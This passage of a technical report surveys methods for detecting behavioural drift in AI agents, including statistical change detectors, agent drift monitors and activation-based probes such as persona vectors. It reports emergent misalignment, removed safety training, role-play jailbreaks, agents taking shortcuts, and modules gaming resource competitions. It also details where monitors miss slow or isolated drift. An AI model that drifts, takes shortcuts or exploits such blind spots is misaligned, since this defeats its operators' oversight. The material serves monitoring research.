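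According to the study's subtitle, deployment practice, not model capability, determines whether an agent complies. The experiment can't establish this, because it didn't compare models. The only other model, GPT-4o, had two runs under the vague instructions, both cut off at a step limit. The experiment also didn't test vague instructions without complaints, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. Voroshilov designed the messages, scored the results and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice. The study is still good evidence that an operator can greatly change an agent's behaviour without changing the model. The shortcut experiment suggests that the choice of model can matter just as much, since shortcut rates ranged from zero to 17%.

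### Monitoring how a system divides its resources

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes monitoring how a system's parts share its resources instead of judging single outputs. The idea comes from institutional economics. Property rights make theft more expensive than trade without making anyone less greedy, and a designer could likewise arrange a system's internal costs so that good behaviour has the lowest cost.

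In Chai's design, five modules handle exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation. They compete for limited computation, and those that perform well receive more. A table of numbers, W, sets how strongly each module supports or restrains the others, and it changes as the system learns. People monitor each module's share of the computation, changes in W, conflicts between modules, and whether the shares match performance.

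Chai describes three warning signs. If the rules module's share stays near zero for a long time, the system is losing its ability to restrain itself. If one module takes a growing share without performing better, it may be gaming the competition. If W moves far from its starting values without a task-related reason, the system's internal balance is drifting. All three signs could appear while every output still looked acceptable, which makes them attractive for detecting gradual change.

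The proposal has no experimental support of its own. Its account of how modules compete relies on companion papers that Chai lists as submitted manuscripts. The proposal also gives no thresholds for its warnings, and it requires a system with separate modules and budgets, whereas a typical language-model agent uses one model for all the modules' functions.

An operator could try a rough version by logging the share of time an agent spends on each activity, but this share also depends on the surroundings. Suppose the support agent spends 6 minutes per request on work other than checking, and in January checking takes up 23% of its time. If the wait doubles, the agent checks less often, but checking rises to 33% of its time because each check takes longer. If the weight doubles instead, the share falls to 20%. The operator needs to know the number of checks and the length of each one to interpret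 either figure.

### What a replay cannot restore

Some old conditions are impossible to rebuild. The order database has changed since January, and a supplier may have retired the tool or the model version that the agent used then. Even recent conditions can be hard to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to confirm the Claude Code memory bug, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions that staff tried. According to InfoQ, staff were also using different builds from customers.

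A rebuilt tool can also fail without a visible error. In Voroshilov's first simulation, a search with a misspelled field name returned all 415 contacts, and the agent treated them as filtered results. Another fault made ineligible contacts unreachable, so the agent appeared better behaved than it was. He discarded 51 runs because of such faults, and found the second one only by looking for ways the simulation might be preventing the agent from misbehaving.

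If the old model is gone, three cells of the two-by-two table remain: the January log, the June log, and the new system under the old conditions. When both the wait and the weight have doubled, the checking rates in these cells are 88%, 27% and 73%. The operator can conclude that the new system checks less often than the old one under the old conditions, and that the longer wait reduces its rate further. But nobody can measure how often the old system would have checked with the longer wait.

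Even when a replay suggests that the system changed, it doesn't show what changed inside it. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) separates a person's underlying commitments from the process that turns them into answers, and notes that a shift in trade-offs between settings may come from either one. The same is true of an AI agent, and its choices are also compatible with many different rewards.

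Memory can also distort a replay. By June, the support agent may have stored a note that checks take 4 minutes. If it relies on this note during a replay with a 2-minute wait, it will check 73% of the time, and the operator will wrongly conclude that its cost weight has doubled. Stating the wait in every replayed request reduces this risk. The operator can also run the June model with a copy of January's memory. If the rate returns to 88%, the cause is in the notes, and replacing the model or its instructions might not help because the notes can preserve the changed behaviour. This test is possible only if the operator saved the memory in January, along with the instructions, the model version and the tool settings.

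## Statistical tests for deciding that a shift is real

Replays take time to set up, so an operator needs a rule for when a change in the figures justifies one. These figures, such as the weekly share of full checks or the answers to a set of probes, arrive as a stream. A detector compares the stream with a baseline and raises an alarm when chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. The alarm doesn't identify the cause, which may lie outside the model, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

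### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose the coding agent answers 100 probes a week, each offering a choice between a full check and a quick one. It picks the quick check 50% of the time at first, and this share rises by one point a week. If a monitor compares each week with the week before, the real change is only one point, while chance typically moves the difference by seven points. If it uses the first week as a fixed baseline instead, the real change reaches 26 points after half a year, about four times the typical chance difference.

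A running average of the whole stream falls between the two. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), quality-control engineers and machine-learning researchers use equivalent formulas but choose the reference value differently. The Page–Hinkley test, popular in machine learning, usually uses the running average as its reference. In the example, that average has risen by 13 points after 26 weeks, so the monitor measures only half of the drift.

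A fixed baseline must be accurate because any error in it affects every later comparison. If the baseline uses 100 answers from the first week, chance could easily produce a share of 45% when the true share is 50%. An unchanged agent would then seem five points too high every week, and a detector that accumulates evidence would eventually raise a false alarm. Using 2,500 answers reduces the baseline's typical error from five points to one.

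A shift can also begin during the baseline period. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), performance in long dialogues began to decline at the first turn. A monitor calibrated on those dialogues would have treated some of the decline as normal.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small pieces of evidence until there is enough for an alarm. Let p₀(x) be the probability of an observation x at the old rate and p₁(x) its probability at the suspected new rate. After each observation,

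S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + ln[p₁(x) / p₀(x)]).

A running sum can detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of quick checks. Each quick check adds ln(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.18 and each full check subtracts 0.22, but the sum is never allowed to fall below zero. While the true share is 50%, the steps average −0.02 per answer, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 60%, they average +0.02 per answer.

The alarm threshold depends on how often the operator will accept a false alarm. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states the standard result: with a threshold of ln γ, at least γ observations pass on average before a false alarm, and the average delay after a real change is about

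ln γ / D.

The average evidence per observation after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which here is 0.0201. A threshold of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 limits false alarms to at most about one every 10,000 observations. Dividing this threshold by D gives a detection delay of about 460 observations.

A more sophisticated detector could not do much better. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that a detector needs ln γ units of evidence to meet the limit on false alarms, and each observation supplies D units on average. In that study, which looks for the moment a model starts to hallucinate, each token supplied about 3.5 units, as much evidence as 170 answers in the probe example. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) restates the result that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate, provided that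 the operator knows the rates before and after the shift.

| Share of quick checks rises from 50% to | Evidence per answer | Approximate delay in answers |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.0008 | 11,500 |
| 55% | 0.0050 | 1,840 |
| 60% | 0.0201 | 460 |
| 70% | 0.0823 | 110 |

Halving the size of a shift roughly quadruples the delay in detecting it. At 100 probes a week, the agent takes four to five weeks to give 460 answers, but more than two years to give 11,500.

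The threshold of 9.2 is conservative. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) notes that the exact relation between threshold and performance is hard to compute, so the usual rule relies on a lower bound. By a standard approximation, the actual interval between false alarms in this example is about 600,000 observations. A threshold of about 5.1 would reduce that interval to 10,000 observations and the detection delay to a little over 200. An operator can find such a threshold by simulating an agent whose share stays at 50%.

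CUSUM assumes a single jump, but it can also detect gradual drift. In this version, the sum starts to climb on average once the true share passes 55%. If the share rises by one point a week, the alarm comes around week 11, at a share of about 61%.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. A chatbot's answers can vary from day to day, and if a whole day's answers shift together, 100 of them contain much less information than 100 independent answers. The operator can treat each day's average as one observation and set the threshold from the variation between ordinary days.

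Operators shouldn't assume that a drift detector tuned on one language model will work on its replacement. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* developed detection rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. Its CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simple threshold on another measure detected 11 of the drifting dialogues with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable ones, respectively.

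### The betting test

CUSUM needs a guess at what the new behaviour will look like. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this by having a small neural network learn the difference during the test. The network bets that it can tell the current model's behaviour from the baseline model's, and its winnings measure the evidence. The test works as follows:

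1. Send a prompt to both models and score each reply from 0 to 1. Call the baseline model's score b and the current model's score b′.
2. Apply a betting function φ, which the network has learned from earlier prompts only. Training pushes φ to give higher values to the baseline model's scores than to the current model's. Its values stay between −q and q, where q is less than one half.
3. Compute the betting score, [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε), where ε is the tolerance.
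4. Multiply the wealth, which starts at 1, by this score.
5. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/α. Otherwise, train the network on the new scores and continue.

If the models behave alike and ε is zero, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the expected change in wealth is zero, whatever the bet. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. With α = 5%, the alarm comes at a wealth of 20, and the operator can check after every prompt without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%. By contrast, an ordinary significance test run at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches will give a false alarm about 19% of the time.

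For the coding agent, the score could be 1 for a full check and 0 for a quick one, with φ equal to 0.2 and −0.2 respectively. The wealth is then multiplied by 1.4 when only the January agent does the full check, multiplied by 0.6 when only the current agent does, and otherwise unchanged. If the January agent does full checks 88% of the time and the current one 73%, the first outcome occurs in 24% of pairs and the second in 9%. The wealth therefore grows by about 3.6% per pair on average and reaches 20 after about 85 pairs.

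A positive ε makes every bet slightly worse, so the wealth grows only if the difference is large enough to offset this. Richter and colleagues measure the difference by the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed φ can achieve. They prove that if the difference is at most ε, the chance of a false alarm is still at most α.

Betting and CUSUM are closely related. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) notes that when both distributions are known, the bet that grows wealth fastest is the ratio p₁(x) / p₀(x), whose logarithm CUSUM adds up. But CUSUM never falls below zero, whereas a bettor's losses remain. With the fixed bet in the example, 1,000 pairs before any change would shrink the wealth so much that detecting a later drop to 73% would take about 600 pairs instead of 85. A trained network would lose less by learning to make smaller bets. CUSUM avoids these losses but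 will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, while the betting test limits the chance of ever raising one.

### Toxicity and translation experiments

Richter and colleagues ran the test with α = 5% in several settings. With a tolerance of zero, any change in the distribution of scores counts as a shift.

| Models compared | Tolerance | Prompts per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and versions without its safety training | 0 | Up to 2,000 | Almost 80% of runs detected even the closest versions |
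| Three original models, each with itself | 0 | Up to 4,000 | False alarms in under 5% of runs |
| Llama 3 8B and five versions trained on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | Up to 4,000 | Every run detected the change |
| Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B, translation | 0.0072 | 100 | Nearly every run detected the difference |
| Llama 3 70B and Aya-23-35B, translation | 0.0604 | Up to 600 | No run detected a difference |

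In the first three rows, an automated service scored replies for toxicity. To remove the safety training, the team fine-tuned the models on 50,000 unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints. Checkpoints further from the original model took fewer prompts to detect.

The third row is closer to a routine update. The team trained Llama 3 on ordinary tasks such as classification and turning code into text, and toxicity rose each time. The most toxic version, trained on a mix of code description, stereotype detection and sentence changes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

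The false-alarm figures come from only 24 runs per model, so they would be weak evidence without the mathematical guarantee. In two settings where the tolerance exceeded a model's estimated distance from the original, 3 of 24 runs raised an alarm. If the true rate was 5%, chance would produce at least that many about 12% of the time, and the estimated distances may be wrong. The team also repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch of 25 prompts. It gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs for two of the three models, while the betting test gave a false alarm in 1 of 24 runs for one model. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to show much.

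Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss isolated changes. If the coding agent stops doing full checks only on payment code, which makes up 1% of edits, the overall share of edits that get full checks falls by less than one percentage point. Even a well-tuned CUSUM would need around 24,000 decisions to detect that drop. With separate probes about payment code, the operator would notice the change almost at once.

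The test also needs a function that scores the behaviour, though the scores can contain random errors. When the team added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rate. Having no scoring function is a bigger obstacle, and the team says that one for deception may be hard to design from prompts and replies alone. The coding agent's behaviour is easy to score because the log records which check it ran.

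### Detectors proposed for agents

Other detectors summarise an agent's behaviour in a single number. They include the drift detector in MI9, by Wang and colleagues; the Goal Drift Index in *SAHOO*, by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026); and the entropy measure in *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, by Fadli (2025).

| Detector | What it measures | Baseline | Alarm |
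|---|---|---|---|
| MI9 | Frequency and order of logged events, tool use, response times | Past behaviour under the same goal | Statistically significant deviation |
| Goal Drift Index | Meaning, vocabulary, layout and spread of replies | The initial model's replies | Index above 0.44 |
| Entropy measure | Spread of replies over five classes | The previous reading | Change of more than 0.001 |

MI9 compares event frequencies using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*,

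JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M),

where P and Q are the two sets of frequencies, M is their average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 0.69 for no overlap. The coding agent's fall from 88% to 73% full checks gives 0.018. With 400 decisions in each period, chance alone would give an average of about 0.0006, so the shift would stand out. But if the log divided 400 events into 50 common types, chance alone would give about 0.03, and the shift could disappear in the noise. The operator therefore has to choose which events to count.

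Keeping a separate baseline for each goal prevents alarms when someone gives the agent a different job. Wang and colleagues' example is a compliance agent that sends fewer alerts even though its goal of monitoring trading thresholds hasn't changed. This is very similar to the checking agent's drift. However, MI9 also adapts its alarm thresholds to past variation. If that variation includes slow drift, the alarm thresholds could widen too.

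Sahoo and colleagues calculate their index as

GDI = 0.38 · semantic + 0.29 · distributional + 0.21 · structural + 0.12 · lexical.

The semantic part compares the meanings of two replies using embeddings, and the distributional part compares collections of recent embeddings. The structural part compares features such as length and lists, and the lexical part compares word frequencies. Each comparison is with the initial model, so small changes can add up. Sahoo and colleagues chose this baseline to keep short-term variation from hiding long-term drift.

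Fadli's measure uses a classifier to sort 50 to 100 sampled replies into five classes: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, appropriate refusal, inappropriate refusal, and off-topic. If pᵢ is the share of replies in class i, the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ.

This number measures how mixed the replies are but not which class dominates. A model scores 0 whether its replies are all aligned or all misaligned. The coding agent would probably score 0 throughout its drift, because a full check and a quick one are both helpful and permitted.

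The alarm rule has two further problems. A drift of 0.0009 per reading would never trigger it, however long the drift continued. The rule would also raise alarms almost constantly because of sampling noise, which Fadli estimates accounts for 78% of the variance in the readings. With 50 replies, a second reply leaving the main class raises the entropy from 0.098 to 0.168, an increase of 70 times the alarm threshold.

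There is little evidence that any of the three can detect slow drift. Wang and colleagues report that MI9 as a whole detected 99.81% of violations in 1,033 scenarios, but Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the monitoring logs and judged the results. The scenarios include prompt injection, data poisoning and 362 harmless cases, but no category covers gradual drift. Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for MI9's drift detector.

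Sahoo and colleagues had Qwen3-8B repeatedly revise its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. They learned the index's weights and threshold from only 18 tasks with three revisions each. The truthfulness answers broke the study's rules 170 times, mostly by making things up, while the coding and mathematics answers never did. Yet the index averaged 0.354 for truthfulness and 0.320 and 0.330 for the other two, all below the threshold, so the averages barely reflected this difference. They also report in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did.

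Fadli's classifier agreed well with human labels, but the drift came from simulated interactions. Less-aligned models reportedly gained about 0.013 units of entropy per step over 1,000 steps, but at that rate entropy would pass its maximum of 1.61 (ln 5) after about 124 steps, and the reported final value averages 0.70. The study also used earlier models in place of untrained versions of Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, which were unavailable.

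A change in wording could trigger two of the three detectors. In the Goal Drift Index, a completely new layout adds 0.21 and a completely new vocabulary adds 0.12, which together make three quarters of the alarm threshold. Replies with unrelated meanings add only about 0.19 through the semantic part, because their embeddings are roughly perpendicular and the semantic scale reaches 1 only for opposite embeddings. An update that made the coding agent write longer reports with more lists would therefore raise the index more easily than one that made it skip checks.

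The entropy alarm would go off if new wording caused the classifier to put one reply in a different class. Fadli found that random errors in 10% of the labels changed the entropy by less than 0.02 and considered this robust, but 0.02 is 20 times the alarm threshold. MI9 counts events instead of words, so rephrased replies wouldn't affect it, but a renamed tool could. A slower server could too, because MI9 also measures response times.

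### Setting a tolerance

One way to choose a tolerance is to measure how much an unchanged system varies. Richter and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.0038 by comparing Llama 3 with itself under different sampling settings. For translation, they used the distance between simple prompts and prompts with worked examples, reasoning that a change of model matters only if it has more effect than a change of prompt. The resulting tolerance was 0.0072 for the 8B model but 0.0604 for the 70B model, because the worked examples helped the larger model far more. The larger tolerance may be why the test found no difference between the 70B model and Aya-23-35B. This method would give a generous tolerance to a system that is very sensitive to its prompt, although its operator may have more reason to worry.

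The tolerance can also be based on how much harm a shift would do. Suppose the operator can accept a fall in the coding agent's exchange rate from 30 minutes of waiting to 25, which is equivalent to a rise in its cost weight from 0.10 to 0.12. That rise lowers the share of full checks by 2 percentage points on edits with a ten-minute wait, but by 15 on the earlier probe with a 30-minute wait. A single tolerance of five points would be too loose for the ordinary edits and too strict for the probe, so it makes more sense to set the tolerance in minutes or cost weight and convert it for each measurement.

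A tolerance can also make a test less sensitive than its setting suggests. In the betting example, a tolerated fall of five points corresponds to ε = 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Detecting a fall of 15 points then takes about 200 pairs instead of 85. A fall of eight points exceeds the tolerance, but the wealth usually shrinks, so the test will probably never raise an alarm. This is because long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the betting score, which can be negative even when the average score is above 1. The example contradicts Richter and colleagues, who treat a distance above ε as equivalent to positive growth. With these bets, detection becomes reliable only when the fall reaches about 11 points.

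*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) puts the tolerance inside the bet, which avoids this problem. It multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ · (Z − δ),

where Z is an estimate of the change from one labelled prompt, δ is the tolerated change and λ is the size of the bet. If the true change is greater than δ, a small enough bet will grow. For the coding agent, Z could be the January score minus the current score. With δ = 0.05 and a well-chosen λ, a fall of eight points takes about 1,800 pairs to detect. At 100 pairs a week, that is more than four months. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* warns that a test that is certain to raise an alarm eventually may still do so too late. The operator should therefore calculate the delay for the smallest harmful change before relying on the test.

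#### Many probes at once

Watching 50 independent probes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, gives a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of probes, so each probe gets 0.1% and its wealth must reach 1,000 instead of 20. The extra delay is moderate because wealth grows exponentially. In the earlier example with zero tolerance, detection would take about 200 pairs instead of 85. For CUSUM, the threshold would rise from 9.2 to 13.1 and the delay from about 460 answers to 650.

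The operator can also average the wealth of all 50 probes and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. This keeps the overall risk at 5% even if the probes are related. It is never slower than the Bonferroni correction, since one probe with a wealth of 1,000 brings the average to at least 20, and it is faster when several probes shift together. That is likely if the agent's cost weight has risen, because every probe that involves waiting should move.

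Richter and colleagues' test can also cover several behaviours at once if the network takes all of their scores as input. This works with no tolerance or with one overall tolerance. For a separate tolerance on each behaviour, they suggest running parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction. Separate tolerances are useful when some changes matter more than others. For example, an operator might accept a moderate shift in report length but almost none in the agent's willingness to disable tests.

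#### Changes the operator intended

An operator who changes an agent on purpose should write down the expected effect beforehand. Suppose a new instruction tells the coding agent to skip full checks on documentation. The rate of full checks should fall almost to zero for documentation and stay the same for code. The operator can set a new baseline for documentation and keep the old one for code. If checks on code also become rarer, the instruction has had an unintended effect. MI9 applies a similar rule to goals, adopting a new baseline only when the agent's behaviour and outside information support the declared change.

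Resetting every baseline after each update would bring back the moving baseline, with one step per release. To prevent this, the operator can keep the January measurements and subtract only the approved changes:

unexplained shift = current gap − January gap − sum of approved shifts.

The calculation uses log-odds because changes in percentages can't be added directly. If the coding agent's gap has fallen from 2.0 to 1.0 and approved changes account for 0.5 of the fall, the other 0.5 still needs an explanation. The total approved change also needs a limit, because five approved reductions of 0.2 would account for the whole decline.

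## Measuring change inside the model

If the coding agent does the full check 99.99% of the time in January and 99.9% in June, its utility gap has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, but a hundred answers from either month would probably all be the same. Someone who can read the numbers inside the model, or its answer probabilities, might notice the fall before any choice changes.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token, and these numbers are its *activations*. A single number is usually hard to interpret, but many concepts correspond to a *direction*, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the whole list. To measure how far an activation h lies along a direction d, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results:

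projection = h · d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

With only two numbers in each list, an activation of (3, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). If an update changes the activation for the same prompt to (2, 3), the projection rises to 3.6.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic and elsewhere introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows their method with these steps:

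1. Write five versions of an instruction that encourages the trait and five of one that encourages its opposite.
2. Ask the model 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. Keep the answers that a judge model scores at least 50 out of 100 for showing the intended trait and for coherence.
3. Average the activations over the tokens of the answers, separately for each kind.
4. Subtract one average from the other: v = average with the trait − average with its opposite.

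The subtraction removes what the two sets of answers have in common, such as the topics of the questions. To monitor the model, the operator records its activations on new text, projects them onto v, and watches whether the result changes.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested how well such directions reveal shifts caused by training. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on data such as risky financial advice, which can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Every ten training steps, they gave the current version 115 neutral prompts and calculated

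shift = (average activation now − average activation before training) · d.

A regression fitted on other training runs predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the shifts. The team classed a version as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers misaligned, which was true of 217 of the 468 versions tested. The team compared a persona vector for "evil" with seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

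| What the monitor used | Type of regression | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" persona vector | Weighted sum | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven trait directions | Weighted sum | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Total movement of the activations | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |

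The evil vector missed few dangerous versions but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The seven directions did much better with a random forest, which uses many decision trees and can respond to combinations of shifts. With a simple weighted sum, they missed more dangerous versions than the evil vector did.

The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, its first alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four runs, at the same version in 16 and afterwards in four. All five of its false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings. But the monitor's main advantage is that reading activations takes less compute than generating and judging answers for every version.

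A large internal shift can also be harmless. The team trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same prompts. In the Llama and Qwen models, the harmless training moved the seven readings 72% and 65% as far as the dangerous training did, but fewer than 1% of the harmlessly trained models' answers were misaligned. An alarm based only on distance would go off for many ordinary updates. The random forest distinguished the two kinds of training well, missing 6.2% of dangerous versions and flagging 0.9% of safe ones.

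The monitor needs examples of bad training to learn from. It missed 7.6% of dangerous versions when the team left the harmful-advice datasets out of its calibration, and removing the extreme-sports data raised this to 68%. The operator of the coding agent would probably have to train some careless copies on purpose to calibrate a similar monitor.

The method also works better for some traits than others. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built persona vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They then added each vector to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called *steering*, to test whether it strengthened the trait. On a 100-point scale, general style and personality traits rose by an average of 21 points in Qwen3-8B and 11 in gpt-oss-20b. Nine traits of a working agent, such as resourcefulness, rose by an average of only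 4 and 2 points, respectively.

Both models already scored at least 70 on those nine traits, so their scores had limited room to rise. A coding agent that became careless would move in the other direction, which Zeng and colleagues did not test by subtracting the vectors. The standard method failed to produce a vector for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples, although a vector from a fine-tuned copy worked. An operator monitoring for a trait that training has suppressed could have the same problem.

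### The assistant axis

A persona vector is useful only if the operator knows which trait to look for. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead measured how far a model moves from its usual character, whatever it moves towards. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They also recorded the models' answers as ordinary assistants, and defined

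assistant axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation across the roles.

The axis closely resembles the main dimension along which the roles differ, so it is less likely to be just a product of how the team defined it.

The team then simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with other language models playing the users. In conversations about coding or writing, all three tested models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's range. They drifted much further in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

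Much of this movement seems to be a response to the latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Each message also depends on the earlier conversation, so these figures don't rule out a cumulative effect. Still, an operator should take readings on the same messages each month.

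Distance from the assistant moderately predicts harmful behaviour. The team first had a model answer an unrelated question in a role, then asked it a harmful one. The model's position on the axis during the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so position explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. What the model moves towards also matters. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

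The axis also affects behaviour. In Qwen and Llama, the team set a minimum τ for the projection and changed the activations by the rule

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis. If the projection is below τ, this adds just enough of v to bring it back, and otherwise it does nothing. With a suitable minimum, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around their safety training, without doing worse on ability tests.

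The axis is probably too broad for monitoring the coding agent. Careful and hasty programmers can both be recognisable assistants, so the agent could halve the time it is willing to wait for a full check without moving far along the axis.

### Reading the value of an option

Few studies have tried to read a utility directly from activations. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, describe theirs as the first to derive such a reading from a model's actual choices. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included maths problems, stories and harmful requests. After fitting utilities to the choices, they trained a *linear probe*, a formula that predicts a task's utility from the activations at the end of its description:

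predicted utility = w · h + b.

Here w is a direction and b is a constant. On held-out tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the team trained the probe without one topic and tested it on that topic, the correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. At a correlation of 0.87, the typical error is about half the standard deviation of the utilities, so the probe's estimate for a single task is fairly rough.

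The probe could have reached this accuracy by recognising popular topics. To check this, the team trained another probe on a separate model's representation of the same text, and that probe was less accurate. They also changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", changes in the probe's readings for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to give the model a new interest. The probe's reading rose more for the task that matched this interest than for any of the other 49 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. A drift monitor should respond this way, although these changes in preference were deliberate and large.

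The team then tested whether the direction influences choices. In Gemma, they added it to the activations for one task's description and subtracted it from those for the other. As they moved the steering from strongly negative to strongly positive, the probability that the model chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The team chose which range of steering strengths to display after seeing the results, but the effect is too large for that choice to explain it.

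The same kind of steering did not work in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there. A direction can therefore predict choices well without giving control over them. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar result for how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the internal states had a steering score of only 0.156, compared with 0.530 for an average of four other directions. *Representation Without Control* (2026) explains that a model may contain readable information that plays no part in its decisions. A monitor can still use such a direction while it correlates with the model's choices, but an update could change the choices without changing the reading.

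If steering works, it also lets the operator convert readings into utility gaps. According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), a preference's log-odds change roughly in proportion to steering strength, within a limited range. Suppose that adding one unit of a direction lowers the coding agent's gap by 0.5. If the agent's activations have moved two units in that direction since January, the operator would predict that the gap has fallen by 1.0. The prediction could be wrong, because an update usually changes the activations in other ways too.

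### Why a trait direction is not a cost weight

Suppose the operator builds a persona vector for thoroughness and finds that the coding agent's projection onto it has fallen. The agent may put more weight on each minute or value the full check less, or it may have read in its notes that the test queue is longer. The projection is a single number, so the operator can't tell from it which explanation is right.

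To find a cost weight, the operator needs readings at several costs. A utility probe could in principle provide them. The operator would describe the same full check with different waits and read its utility each time:

| Wait for the full check | January reading | June reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 minutes | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 30 minutes | 0.0 | −3.0 |

In this invented example, the utility falls by 0.10 per minute of waiting in January and by 0.20 in June, so the cost weight has doubled. Many of the probe's errors should cancel because only the wait differs between descriptions. Gilg and colleagues did not run such a test, and a probe trained on choices between whole tasks might barely respond to a change in the number of minutes.

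*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* comes closer to measuring how much weight a model gives to time. It trains probes to locate the model's orientation towards the near or distant future, then steers the model along the resulting direction to test whether its choices change. But a preference between near and distant outcomes is different from how much an agent would give up to avoid ten minutes of waiting.

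### When a direction stops fitting

An operator can't assume that a direction found in January will still work after an update. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to behave like a sadist and applied the original probe to the new version. The probe's predictions had a correlation of −0.10 with the new version's utilities. A probe trained on the new version reached 0.71, so the model's preferences were still readable, but along a different direction. The original probe for Llama-3.1-8B transferred better. It predicted the preferences of all 11 fine-tuned characters better than assuming that they matched the original model's, although the team picked the best layer for each character.

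Nghiem and colleagues also found that their monitor often needed recalibration. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had not been calibrated on, the random forest missed every dangerous version before recalibration and 16.4% afterward. The monitor also failed to detect models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not make it reliable.

A changed reading can also come from the text rather than from the model. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) points out that a claim about staying near the assistant axis must specify which version of the model reads the text. If both versions read the new answers and the old version also reads the old ones, the operator can calculate

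total shift = [old model on new text − old model on old text] + [new model on new text − old model on new text].

The first bracket measures how the answers changed, and the second measures how the model's representation of the same text changed. The second could be large just because the update rearranged the model's activations. The operator can check whether the direction still fits by comparing its readings with newly collected choices from the new version. Fitting a new direction may restore accuracy, but its readings may not be on the same scale as January's.

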